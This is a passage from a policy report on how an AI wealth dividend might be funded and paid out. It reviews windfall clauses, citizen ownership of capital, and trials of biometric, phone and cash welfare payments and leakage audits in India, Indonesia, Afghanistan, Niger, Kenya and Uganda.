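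The result depends on strong assumptions: there is one winner, a disaster hurts every company equally, nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, but that finding covers only the period before there is anything to pay. Once the winner has the prize and the danger has passed, it does better by keeping the money. If it has pledged everything and values a donated dollar at 60 cents, refusing to pay gains it 40% of the prize. Rivals who foresee the refusal have no reason to compete more cautiously during the race, so the safety benefit disappears as well. Bova and colleagues accept that credibility is a challenge and argue that companies with so much to gain have a powerful incentive to find a way to bind themselves,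 but that incentive does not show that such a way exists.

### Control over capital

Another response to the commitment problem is to give people some power over the assets that produce the income. Trammell and Ho's ranking also includes philanthropy at the bottom, below basic income, and an extreme form of basic capital at the top.

| Scheme | What citizens control | What the payments depend on |
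|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The goodwill of rich owners |
| Universal basic income | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | The state's power and willingness to tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, in a state that is also a shareholder | The state's willingness to keep the fund and pay from it |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Laws that protect small shareholders |
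| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can shut down some of the machines | Citizens' hold on the devices |

A fund or citizen that owns shares can collect dividends wherever the company moves, while a tax authority often cannot collect taxes after a move. If citizens hold the same class of share as other investors, the company also cannot cut their dividend without cutting everyone's, which gives it a much stronger reason not to default. This protection weakens if citizens get a special class of their own. A public fund still leaves the state free to spend the dividends on something else, and it makes the state a shareholder in companies it has to regulate. Individual ownership needs limits too. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their basic capital or accumulate other people's, or its effect on inequality would collapse.

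Trammell and Ho use the kill switches, which they admit sound cartoonish and do not recommend, to illustrate the power workers now have to switch off some labour by striking. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factories and cities needed literate workers, who could then organise and strike. If robots do all the work, nobody can strike, and governments and companies will have less reason to listen to people who depend on a monthly payment. On this argument, income without control is safe only as long as those in power choose to continue it.

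They also reply that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. The system supports itself because taxpayers fund the courts that punish anyone who stops paying. In principle, such a system could last indefinitely after work has gone.

The reply shows that people without economic power do not automatically lose their income, but it is weaker evidence about a society where almost nobody has that power. Many pensioners paid into the system for decades, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. They also vote, and their governments still need workers' taxes and cooperation. Trammell and Ho add that if a stable habit among the powerful were enough of a guarantee, we could also rely on robot owners to keep each other generous, and they know of nobody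 who proposes this.

People may have a better chance of getting more than a promise if they ask early. Workers who still have bargaining power could trade it for shares or constitutional rights, but they will have less to trade if the value of their labour falls. Developers also have limited time to commit, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall will find a windfall clause too expensive to sign.

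## Trials of payments made by governments

Even when a government sends all the money it promised, local officials may take some before it reaches recipients. Governments in India and Indonesia have let economists test whether a different payment system can reduce this kind of corruption, the danger that Global Dialogues participants most often saw in an AI wealth fund. In each trial the government and the programme stayed the same, so the results help show whether a state that people have good reason to distrust could still make the payments.

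### Comparing records with recipients

Officials who steal do not write it down, so researchers take the government's list of payments, find the people on it and ask them what they received. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, give the example of a worker on a public jobs scheme who has earned 100 rupees. The official who runs the worksite reports 150 rupees, hands over 90 and keeps 60. Then

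leakage = (150 − 90) ÷ 150 = 40%

The worker can notice only the missing 10 rupees, because the other 50 come from distant taxpayers. Earlier research in the same area found that this kind of over-reporting was the most common. In the extreme form of this, officials claim wages for "ghosts", people who do not exist, or for "quasi-ghosts", real people who did no work and do not know their names are being used.

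The method can go wrong if people forget, lie to protect an official or appear in the records more than once. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, there were 1.9 times as many job cards as households holding them. Suppose a family has two cards, each with 100 rupees of recorded pay, and receives 120 rupees in all. A researcher who compares one card with the family's total pay will find that the family received 20 rupees too much, when 80 of the 200 rupees are missing. The uncorrected figures in Andhra Pradesh showed this kind of impossible negative leakage, with households appearing to receive more than the government paid out, so Muralidharan and colleagues scaled up the official payments to allow for the extra cards. They also counted workers on surprise visits to worksites, and the counts were imprecise but consistent with what households said.

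A randomised trial makes such errors less harmful. If people forget equally often in places with and without the new system, the estimated level of leakage will be wrong, but the estimated difference between the two groups will still be about right.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh wanted to change how it paid wages under India's rural jobs scheme and small monthly pensions to elderly, widowed and disabled people. The jobs scheme guaranteed each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The state sent the wages through district and subdistrict offices to workers' post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, gave their passbooks to the worksite official, who withdrew the cash in bulk and handed it out in the village.

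Under the new system, the state sent the money to a bank, which hired a payments company, which hired a woman in each village to pay people there. The rules required her to live in the village and not be related to its officials. Recipients gave their fingerprints and got a smartcard linked to a bank account. To collect money, they put the card in a reader and scanned a finger, and the machine printed a receipt. The banks and their partners received 2% of what they paid out.

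The researchers chose by lottery which subdistricts would switch first. They compared 112 that switched early with 45 that switched about two years later. Together, these subdistricts had about 19 million people. The results for the jobs scheme in 2012 were as follows.

| Jobs scheme | Old system | Smartcard subdistricts |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for wages | 34 days | 24 to 28 days |
| Time spent collecting a payment | 112 minutes | 90 minutes |
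| Weekly pay that households reported | 146 rupees | 181 rupees |
| Households that got work in the study period | 42% | 49% |
| Estimated leakage | 30.7% | 18% |

The state spent no more than before, so the extra pay came from money that had been going missing. Leakage in the pension scheme started much lower, at about 6%, and roughly halved. The correction for extra job cards makes the two leakage figures for the jobs scheme less certain (p = 0.11), but the rise in reported pay does not depend on that correction. On these estimates, the new system prevented the theft of $38.5 million a year from workers in the eight study districts and cost about $4 million to run.

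The reform did this even though, after two years, only about 50% of payments in the early subdistricts went to people with smartcards. Muralidharan and colleagues compared villages and people within those subdistricts to find out which part of the reform had mattered. Payments became faster for everyone in villages that had switched to the banks, with or without a card, but leakage fell only among people who had cards. This suggests that a better-run payment chain saves time and that fingerprint checks prevent theft. The comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because people with cards may have differed from people without them in other ways.

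Most of the reduction in theft seems to have come from quasi-ghosts, real people in whose names officials had been collecting wages. Once these people had to appear in person, officials could no longer do this, and many apparently gave them actual work instead. Muralidharan and colleagues think budget caps stopped officials from making up the loss by claiming for more people. Officials also still had a reason to run the scheme, since nearly a fifth of the money was going missing even under the new system.

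Among people who had used or enrolled for the cards, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred the new system. But most also worried about losing the card or finding the reader broken, and only 29% of the workers trusted the system enough to deposit their own money in the account. A dividend would only require people to trust the system to pay them, which the workers did.

Support for the smartcards was wide but quiet. Local officials, who were losing income, sent their superiors far more bad stories about the cards than good ones, and the state nearly scrapped the project in 2013. Muralidharan and colleagues say it kept the project partly because of their results. J-PAL, the research network that arranged the trial with the state, reports in *Smartcards for smarter payments* that the findings later informed national policy on biometric identity cards. It also concludes that such systems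 can reduce corruption without excluding recipients. However, Andhra Pradesh avoided excluding people by letting anyone without a card, or whose fingerprint did not match, still be paid by hand. This left ghost recipients on the lists, and their number did not fall measurably.

### Fingerprint checks without the exception

The eastern state of Jharkhand was much stricter with food rations. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* describes how it made the change in two stages, and most other states did the same on the central government's instructions. First it put electronic readers in the shops that sell subsidised grain. People had to get an Aadhaar number, India's biometric identity number, link it to their ration account and scan a finger when they bought food. Later the state used the readers' records to decide how much grain to send each shop, and sent less to shops that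 should have had some left.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the first stage with a randomised trial in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage, and people who had not linked an identity number beforehand received about 10% less food. The check confirms who is collecting the food, but a shopkeeper can still hand over four kilos and record five. The second stage coincided with a large fall in leakage, but recipients also got less food, apparently because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain passed on the cut in their supplies. The evidence for the second stage's effects is weaker because the state introduced it everywhere at once. Across the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

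Critics had reported the harm while it was happening. According to Scroll.in, the economist Jean Drèze calculated from government data that cardholders in Ranchi district received only 49% of their grain entitlement after the check became compulsory. The figure does not measure how much of the shortfall the check caused, because cardholders may already have been getting less than their entitlement. The Wire reports that cancelled ration cards were a separate cause of exclusion. In 2017 the state's most senior civil servant said the state would cancel every card not linked to an Aadhaar number, and the food minister confirmed that one family, a member of which later died, had lost its card for this reason.

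In the government's accounts, a payment wrongly denied to a real person looks the same as one saved by removing a ghost. If a list has 1,000 real people and 100 ghosts, a strict check might remove all the ghosts but also turn away 50 real people. Spending would fall by 150 payments, and a minister could truthfully announce a saving of nearly 14%, though a third of it would be money owed to real people. The error can be discovered only by finding the people who were turned away.

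### Debit cards for rice in Indonesia

Indonesia's largest anti-poverty programme delivered 10 kilos of rice a month for each of 15 million poor households, but village officials divided it among many more families, some of them well off. In 2017 the government began giving the intended households a debit card instead, loaded each month with 110,000 rupiah (about $8) that they could spend on rice or eggs at private shops. It could not afford to switch every district in 2018, so it chose 42 at random from the 105 that were ready. The 105 districts have 53 million people. *Electronic Food Vouchers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) used the national household survey to compare the 42 districts with the other 63.

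Under the old system, recipients got roughly their full entitlement in 24% of the months in which they got anything. With the cards, this rose to between 81% and 92%, depending on the measure. The households the programme was meant for received 46% more as a group. Among the poorest 15%, the share below the poverty line fell from 21.0% to 16.7%. Running costs fell from about 4% of the benefits to 2% or less.

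Yet the total amount of missing aid did not fall. Households in both groups of districts reported receiving only about 59% of what the government meant to spend. Banerjee and colleagues caution that reporting errors may affect this figure, but the difference between the groups was close to zero. They count aid as leaked only if it reached no household. The definition used here also includes aid that went to families it was not meant for, and by that definition the cards reduced leakage substantially.

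Poorer households were also 16% less likely to receive anything under the new system, compared with 49% for better-off households. Officials had sometimes used their discretion to help poor families missing from the government's list, and they lost that discretion when the cards were introduced. Even in the districts with cards, only about 35% of the households with the lowest predicted incomes received the full amount in a given month, up from less than 14%. Whether cards do more good than harm therefore depends on how accurate the list is and how village officials would otherwise have used their discretion.

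An AI dividend paid to everyone would avoid this source of error because it would not need a list of the poor. It would still need a list that includes each person once, so the problems in Jharkhand with lost cards, worn fingerprints and mismatched names would remain.

### Checking the officials instead

Most of these reforms put the burden of proof on recipients. Telangana, which was part of Andhra Pradesh until 2014, tried putting it on officials. In 2018 the state gave nearly $1 billion to 5.7 million farmers. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and Weaver (2021) randomly chose areas and told the officials there that someone would phone farmers to ask whether they had been paid. The number of farmers who did not receive their money fell by 7.8%, at a cost of 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered.

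The effect is modest, since more than nine in ten of the farmers who would have missed out still did. But phone calls are cheap, and they can't cut anyone off from payments by mistake. They also identify people who haven't received money they are owed, which a fingerprint reader at the cash point cannot do. However, they miss people who have no phone or whose number the government doesn't have, and these people are likely to be among the poorest.

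### Who defends a reform

In 2012, Bihar, one of India's poorest states, changed how money for the jobs scheme reached its village councils. Each council had been getting an advance. When that ran out, it had to request more through two higher layers of officials, which took three months on average. The names of the workers it had paid often appeared in the public database only months later. Under the new rules, a council received money for wages only after entering each worker's name and the amount owed, and the money then came automatically, without anyone else's approval.

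*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in an area with 33 million people, where 69 of 195 subdistricts were randomly chosen to use the new rules for seven months. Spending in those subdistricts was 24% lower. A separate survey of 9,670 households found no fall in the amount of work people did, and surveyors found just as many completed projects. The researchers looked for listed workers in a census of villagers and estimated that there were about 5% fewer nonexistent workers on the lists. Officials in the scheme had to declare their assets, and their median declared wealth was 14% lower in the subdistricts with the new rules.

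None of these measures is strong enough alone. Only about 3% of the surveyed households had worked on the scheme during the trial, which makes the survey imprecise, and corrupt officials may lie about their wealth. One of the researchers also helped design the reform while heading the state's rural development department. Still, the measures come from different sources and are consistent, and the lottery makes it unlikely that other differences between subdistricts explain the results.

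Workers gained almost nothing from the reform. They received none of the savings, and their wages came later because the councils had to travel to enter the data and the bank held small requests to process them in batches. In the first few months, workers in the trial areas waited 46 days longer than the usual 70. Officials lobbied hard against the new rules, and the only figures then available showed lower spending and slower payment, which made the programme look like it was declining. The state ended the reform in April 2013.

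The central government, which paid for the scheme and so gained from the savings, kept promoting a similar system and cited the Bihar results in support. By 2015 nearly all of India had adopted it. Comparing districts before and after they switched, Banerjee and colleagues found that spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed down for years, so officials did not quickly find a way around the system. There was no household survey this time, so some of the fall may have come from people not getting work they wanted.

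Both Indian jobs trials reduced theft. In Andhra Pradesh the money saved went to the workers, whose support helped to save the reform. Nobody in the villages of Bihar had a reason to defend the change, because the savings there went to a distant treasury. A government or fund that wants its anti-theft measures to last would do well to pay out some of what it recovers, visibly and on time.

### Money that is never sent

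Each of these trials involved a programme that already had a budget and a government willing to let researchers look for theft. Muralidharan and colleagues note that Andhra Pradesh had a reputation for good administration and that its senior officials gave the smartcards a great deal of attention. Rulers who profit from the theft would probably refuse a trial, so there is little trial evidence about the governments people have most reason to distrust.

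The trials also cannot show whether a government will fund a programme at all. Work under the jobs scheme was a legal right, yet only 3.5% of households in the comparison areas of Andhra Pradesh said that people in their village could get work whenever they wanted it. In Bihar, 77% of the households that wanted work in 2009–10 could not get it. Limited local capacity was part of the reason, but so were limits on spending, which fingerprint readers do not change. During the Bihar trial, the central government froze the state's funds for several months because of poor paperwork. The freeze affected subdistricts under both the old and new rules, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much harm it did.

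A budget cut can cancel the gains from a better payment system. In Andhra Pradesh, smartcards raised the estimated amount that reached workers from about 69 to 82 rupees of every 100 sent. A 16% budget cut would then have left workers no better off than before. An AI dividend would similarly depend on whether the government taxes developers and keeps spending the revenue on the dividend, and no trial has tested how to make a government do either.

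## Trials of payments that bypass governments

A charity or foundation can pay people whose own government would never set up a dividend, or would steal from it. Private donors have funded several trials of such payments, which show whether the money arrives, what it costs to send and what people do with it. Like the government trials, they provide little evidence on how to raise the money.

### Vouchers by phone in Afghanistan

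Afghanistan under the Taliban is close to the worst case for delivering aid. The economy shrank by about a third after the Taliban returned to power in 2021, women may not travel far without a male guardian, and donors fear that officials will take whatever they send. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of digital payments to 2,409 extremely poor households headed by women in Kabul, Herat and Mazar-i-Sharif. Nearly two-thirds of the women had never been to school.

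The government was not among the organisations that shared the work. A private foundation gave the money to Uplift Afghanistan, an American nonprofit, which acted as custodian. Elected community councils, which date from before the Taliban's return, sorted local households by wealth at public meetings and nominated women from the poorest group. An Afghan charity supported the councils, and HesabPay, an Afghan payments company, ran the payment system.

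Each woman went to one training session, where she opened a HesabPay account and made a practice purchase at a nearby shop. Every two weeks for two months, Uplift sent her 4,000 afghanis (about $45) as a digital voucher. She could pay with a card that had a printed code and confirm the purchase on a basic phone without an internet connection. HesabPay then moved the money from her account to the shopkeeper's. She could buy anything at more than a thousand shops but could not withdraw cash.

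A lottery assigned 1,208 women to receive vouchers in November and December 2022 and another 1,201 to receive them in the following two months. The researchers compared the two groups while the second was still waiting.

| Past week | Still waiting | Receiving vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the woman skipped meals | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Households where children skipped meals | 87% | 76% |
| Households that regularly ate twice a day | 50% | 59% |
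| Meals of only bread and tea | 13.6 | 12.0 |

The improvements are large for $90 a month, but three-quarters of the households receiving vouchers still had children who skipped meals. The gains in food shrank after the payments ended but were still present at least two months later. Happiness and life satisfaction also rose sharply, and fell back as soon as the payments stopped.

All but three of the women in the first group used their vouchers, and those three had moved to other cities. Before they saw the results, 91 academics and aid specialists predicted on average that only 44% of the women would use them. They also predicted that local authorities would try to tax about 40% of the recipients.

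### Looking for diversion

Callen and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They asked the women whether officials or community leaders had demanded money or food from them or anyone they knew. Only 27 women receiving vouchers said yes to any of these questions, compared with 21 of those still waiting. Because people may be afraid to accuse officials, the researchers also read the women a list of statements and asked only how many were true. Half of the women heard an extra statement, that an official or community leader had asked them for help. If many women had faced such demands, the half with the longer list would have given higher numbers on average. The difference suggests that about 1% had, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. This rules out the experts' 40% but not a rate of 5%.

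According to HesabPay's records, women spent about 74% of the money at shops where they had trained, 21% at other registered shops and 3.5% through accounts belonging to individuals. The researchers reached 19 of the 26 shopkeepers who had helped with the training for a survey, and none of the 19 reported paying bribes or illegal taxes.

These checks have gaps. Shopkeepers and women in a police state may lie to a stranger on the phone, and the seven shopkeepers whom nobody reached may differ from the rest. The councils chose both groups before the lottery, so comparing the groups would not reveal whether women had paid bribes to get on the list. The questions would not reveal it either, because they covered only the past month and the selection happened earlier. Shopkeepers also owe ordinary sales tax, so some of the money could reach the Taliban's treasury legally.

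The programme was also small, with about $434,000 in vouchers. Callen and colleagues suggest that officials may have left the women alone because they were so poor, and acknowledge that a larger scheme could lead to a tax on the payments company. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, has since begun expanding payments through HesabPay to more than 100,000 households, which will be a harder test.

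Delivering $180 to each woman cost $12, or 6.7 cents per dollar delivered. All but $2.44 of the $12 was spent on finding and enrolling her. The World Food Programme's worldwide average for cash aid is 17 cents per dollar, but its operations differ from the trial's in so many ways that the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from digital delivery. The trial could not show this either, because it compared vouchers with no aid.

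### Envelopes and phones in Niger

A trial in Niger did compare cash with mobile payments (Aker, Boumnijel and colleagues, 2016, *Payment Mechanisms and Antipoverty Programs*). During a food crisis in 2010, the charity Concern Worldwide gave women in poor households about $45 a month for five months. The researchers randomly divided 96 villages into three equal groups. Women in the first group travelled to a distribution point and collected cash in an envelope. Women in the second received a mobile phone and cashed their payments with a mobile money agent. Women in the third received a phone but still collected an envelope, so the researchers could separate the effect of being paid by phone from the effect of owning one.

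Women paid by phone travelled half as far as women paid with cash in an envelope, and waited about 30 minutes instead of four hours. Their households ate a 9% to 16% wider variety of foods, and their young children ate an extra third of a meal a day, although the children's weight did not measurably improve. Women who had a phone but were not paid through it did not see these benefits.

Privacy may be part of the reason. Women paid by phone heard a beep when the money arrived, whereas women who collected envelopes often went with relatives and handed over the cash at once. The women paid by phone said they waited until they were alone with their husbands at home to mention the money, which may have given them more say in how to spend it. This explanation rests mostly on group interviews.

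Phone payments did not reduce theft, because there was very little to reduce. About 98% of the women who collected envelopes received their money, and theft took at most about a tenth of the total, even if it accounted for the whole unexplained shortfall. Concern had prevented theft by hiring guards, and security and monitoring took up more than 60% of the budget for handing out cash. Women paid by phone were 4 percentage points less likely to receive a transfer than women who had a phone but collected an envelope.

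The table compares costs in the two countries, assuming that nobody stole anything along the way.

| Method | Sent to each recipient | Cost of delivery | Share of spending that reached recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, digital vouchers | $180 | $12.00 | 94% |
| Niger, envelopes | $225 | $16.43 | 93% |
| Niger, phone payments, including the phone | $225 | $24.14 | 90% |
| Niger, phone payments, without the phone | $225 | $6.78 | 97% |

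Fewer than 30% of the households had owned a phone, so buying phones made the digital method more expensive. The cost of a phone would matter much less if payments continued for several years. But the trial excluded some villages because they had no signal, so its results do not apply to the people who are hardest to pay this way. It also had no comparison group that received no payments, so it shows only which method worked better.

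### Cash and its neighbours in Kenya

Nearly every household in Kenya had a mobile money account by 2014. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends people cash, gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households there, in three instalments through M-Pesa, the country's main mobile money service. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied how this affected the economies of 653 villages, including people who received nothing.

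To see how money spread from village to village, the researchers held two lotteries. The first decided whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in each cluster would receive money, and the second chose the villages. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty, was eligible. The payments were worth more than 15% of the area's yearly output.

Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than similar households elsewhere, about the same gain as the recipients. Each dollar given produced about $2.50 of local economic activity, and prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues suggest that prices rose so little because local businesses could sell more without hiring anyone. The average business outside farming served 1.9 customers an hour.

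The money came from abroad, so nobody nearby paid extra tax to fund it. A global dividend paid from AI gains would have the same advantage in countries without an AI developer, but a dividend funded by taxes within one country would not. The programme also amounted to less than 0.1% of Kenya's national output, so it cannot show how prices would change if everyone in the country received money at once.

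### A promise for twelve years

GiveDirectly's second large Kenyan trial comes closest to testing a lasting dividend. In 195 of its 295 villages, every adult was entitled to payments, 23,000 people in all. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares three payment schemes with the other 100 villages, which received nothing.

| Scheme | Villages | Payment to each adult |
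|---|---|---|
| Long-term basic income | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years |
| Short-term basic income | 80 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500 at the start |

Payments began in 2018, so the long-term scheme is due to run until 2030. The published results come from surveys taken nearly two years later, when people in all three groups had received about the same amount. The long-term villages had 25% more businesses outside farming than the villages without payments, and the income of all businesses after costs was about 50% higher. People did not work less overall, but they moved from farm labour for others to working for themselves. The lump sum had about the same effects on these measures, and the short-term income had smaller ones.

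At that point the long-term and short-term groups differed only in that the long-term group expected ten more years of payments. It appears to have acted on that expectation. Its members paid far more into savings clubs, where members take turns receiving the pot, and seem to have started more businesses. People thus relied on a charity's promise before most of the money had arrived, which a survey question about trust cannot measure. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference in the number of businesses could be due to chance (p was just under 0.15) and the savings figures come from a later phone survey.

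GiveDirectly's records showed payments to at least 90% of the surveyed households in villages entitled to them. Most of the rest lived near village boundaries that GiveDirectly drew differently, or did not match a name in its files. A fund with one list and one map would avoid some of these gaps.

Two of the researchers in the basic income study are directors of GiveDirectly, and one of them also co-wrote the village study. The lead researchers registered their main measures in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who was not involved in the basic income trial, told Michigan Public (2023) that it was well executed. He was struck that the lump sum did so well against a promise worth far more. At $0.75 a day, 12 years of payments come to about $3,300, over six times the lump sum.

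### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence suggests that the benefits of one-off payments can last. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports early results from the Kenyan villages that received $1,000, where recipients were spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. These results are unpublished, and the charity uses them to raise money. Ten-year results are due within a year. A Ugandan grant programme gives reason for caution, since recipients' gains had largely faded after nine years. The gains reappeared at 12 years, during the pandemic, when men who had received grants kept more of their work and income.

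For the 2025 working paper *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker and colleagues returned to the area of the village study and collected records of more than 100,000 births. Deaths before the age of one were 48% lower in households that received the cash. The effect was greatest for families who received money around the time of a birth and lived near a clinic with a doctor.

Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, describes a larger GiveDirectly programme, with a budget of $198 million, in two districts of Malawi. It is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person. Those figures imply payments of about $161 million, or 81% of the budget. The estimate is rough, and the budget may include costs that the Afghan and Niger figures leave out, but it suggests that small trials may understate the cost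 of a large programme. Charities can also lose money to fraud, as GiveDirectly has in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The pattern extends beyond one charity. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, summarises a review of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The review found strong average gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, including food, income, school enrolment and the amount people worked.

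### Whether going around the state weakens it

If a foundation pays people's incomes, they may have less reason to press their government for help, and the government may leave support for the poor to the foundation. Both would make a country more dependent on an outsider that its citizens cannot vote out.

The basic income trial partly tests whether a government withdraws support when people receive payments from elsewhere. Within two years, Banerjee and colleagues found no significant change in the taxes villagers paid or in what they received from the government, and could rule out changes that were large compared with the payments. Other charities did become less common in the short-term and lump-sum villages. The findings on government support may not apply to a national dividend, because a finance ministry could overlook 195 small villages more easily than payments to the whole country.

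The Kenyan findings on child deaths suggest another limit of direct payments. If cash saves the most lives near a clinic with a doctor, its value depends partly on services that payments to individuals do not create. A dividend could therefore lose some of its benefits if it gave a government an excuse to neglect its clinics.

An outside payer might forgo the trust in government that a public programme can build. *Cash Transfers Increase Trust in Local Government* (Evans, Holtemeyer and Kosec, 2019) reports a randomised trial in Tanzania of payments managed by elected village committees. Families had to meet conditions such as sending children to school. Trust in local leaders rose, mainly in elected leaders rather than appointed officials. People's views of their leaders' honesty and responsiveness improved most in villages that had held more public meetings before the trial.

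Uruguay's anti-poverty programme of 2005 to 2007 paid only households whose poverty score fell on one side of a cutoff. Households just on either side were nearly alike, so comparing them comes close to a randomised trial. In *Government Transfers and Political Support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and that the effect outlasted the payments.

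Both results suggest that a state can earn trust by paying people, and that it loses that chance when someone else pays them. Neither shows that outside payments reduce trust. The Uruguayan result also raises a concern, because people gave their support to the party in power. A government that could put its name on an AI dividend would have a reason to protect the payments, but also to raise them before elections.

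Recipients do not always know who funded the help they receive. *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?* (Guiteras and Mobarak, 2015) studied a sanitation programme in Bangladesh that outsiders funded and assigned by lottery. People in the villages that received help gave their local leader some of the credit. Once the researchers told them where the money came from, that credit disappeared. When households won subsidies in a public lottery, the winners gave the leader no more credit than the losers did.

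A fund can therefore influence who gets the credit by how open it is about its role. Concealing that role might please a government whose cooperation the fund needs, but would mislead voters about what their leaders had done. If the fund is open, voters can judge the government on its own record, but local politicians have less to gain from defending the scheme. Openness is the easier choice in a country like Afghanistan, where donors are trying not to support the rulers. Where the government is merely inefficient, a fund could pay people directly and let elected local committees handle recipient lists and complaints, as in Tanzania, so that some of the trust goes to institutions that will remain if the fund leaves.

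### What an outside payer still needs

None of these programmes avoided the state entirely. In Afghanistan, the community councils told the local Taliban authorities what they were doing but refused them any influence over who received vouchers. The researchers acknowledge that working with these women required the authorities' approval. HesabPay operates under a licence from the Taliban-controlled central bank and could lose it.

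Payment companies also have to identify their customers. HesabPay checks identities and compares names with international sanctions lists, and in Kenya people had to register with M-Pesa before GiveDirectly would pay them. Such checks usually rely on documents that only a government issues, so a foundation may find it as hard as a ministry would to pay someone without papers. A government can therefore exclude a minority by withholding identity cards, even if it never sees the fund's list of recipients.

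The phone network is another point of control. In Niger, Concern could encourage the phone company to sign up agents near the villages but could not choose the agents' locations. Governments license phone companies to use the airwaves and can order them to shut down a service.

The government of the country the money comes from can also block payments. In July 2023, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the State Department and the American aid agency from funding Afghanistan if the money supported the Taliban, directly or indirectly. Uplift's money was private, but private donors also have to obey sanctions. A dividend funded by American AI developers would need permission from the US government as well as from the governments of the countries where it paid people.

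Callen and colleagues argue that a single digital system gives an aid agency more bargaining power, because the agency negotiates with fewer local officials and a government that blocked payments would risk losing future aid and attracting bad publicity. But a single system also gives a government one company to threaten instead of hundreds of convoys and cash points. In their trial, closing HesabPay would have gained the Taliban only about $434,000 in vouchers meant for poor women. A government would have much more to gain by threatening a fund that paid everyone in the country, though it would also lose much more if the payments stopped.

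## Audits and investigations of missing money

Auditors and investigators examine ordinary programmes, including ones whose managers would never have agreed to a trial, and often arrive after the money has gone. They rarely have a comparison group, so they are better at estimating how much went missing than at showing what would have prevented the loss. They also tend to look where somebody already suspects theft, so the cases below are probably worse than average.

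### School grants in Uganda

In the early 1990s Uganda's central government gave primary schools a yearly grant for each pupil, to pay for books, chalk and other supplies. It sent the money by cheque to district officials, who had to pass it on. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) compared what the government paid out between 1991 and 1995 with the records of 250 schools. On average, schools had received 13% of the money, and most had received nothing.

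The government's cheque records showed that it had released the grants almost in full, and the districts' books showed that they had received them. But the districts had no reliable records of what they gave each school, so the money must have disappeared at the district level. The schools' records were more believable because parents paid over 60% of the schools' costs and demanded proper accounts. The schools also never sent these records to the government, so they had no reason to understate what they received.

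Some officials stole for themselves, and newspapers reported indictments after the survey became public. But Reinikka and Svensson think most of the money went into local politics, including allowances for councillors and favours for supporters. They found no sign that districts had spent it on other public services.

Most parents and teachers did not know that the grant existed. But teachers knew their own salaries, so officials could not withhold those without complaints. Thieves instead added fake teachers to the payroll, and in 1993 about 20% of the salary money went to these fake teachers.

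Reinikka and Svensson describe the relationship between school and official as bargaining. The official offers the school part of its grant, and the community can accept or go to the trouble of finding out what the government sent and protesting. In a simplified version of their model, a protest costs c and wins the school its full grant with probability π. It is worth making only if π times the missing amount is more than c, so the most an official can keep without provoking one is

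safe theft = c ÷ π

Suppose a school is owed $1,000, and a protest would cost $100 and have a one in four chance of success. The official can keep up to $400 before a protest becomes worthwhile. If the government publishes the amount, so that a protest costs $40 and succeeds half the time, the official can keep only $80. A village too poor to protest may get nothing. In the real data, schools in richer communities received a larger share of their grants, which fits this pattern.

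Similar surveys found that 57% of the money for school supplies and other non-salary costs went missing in Tanzania and 49% in Ghana, though the Ghanaian figure relies on people's memories. In Zambia, schools received most of the money from grants that entitled every school to a fixed amount, but only about a quarter of the money from grants that district officials could allocate as they chose. School staff also understood the fixed grant well, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the rule and how much from staff knowing it.

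### How much the newspapers did

After the survey, the Ugandan government began publishing the monthly payments to districts in newspapers. Reinikka and Svensson returned to the same schools and found that the share of the grant that arrived had risen from 22% in 1995 to about 80% in 2001. The economist Paul Collier and others described this as public scrutiny defeating corruption. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argues that the newspapers explain only part of the increase.

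Schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 percentage points more than schools without it. But the average improvement was about 60 points, so schools without newspapers must have improved by at least 45. Other reforms could explain much of that. The government had been paying each district a lump sum that combined 24 grants, and districts did not have to account for the school money. It replaced the lump sum with separate grants paid into separate accounts. It also abolished school fees in 1997, which made education funding a prominent political issue. Foreign donors made their support depend on the grants reaching schools.

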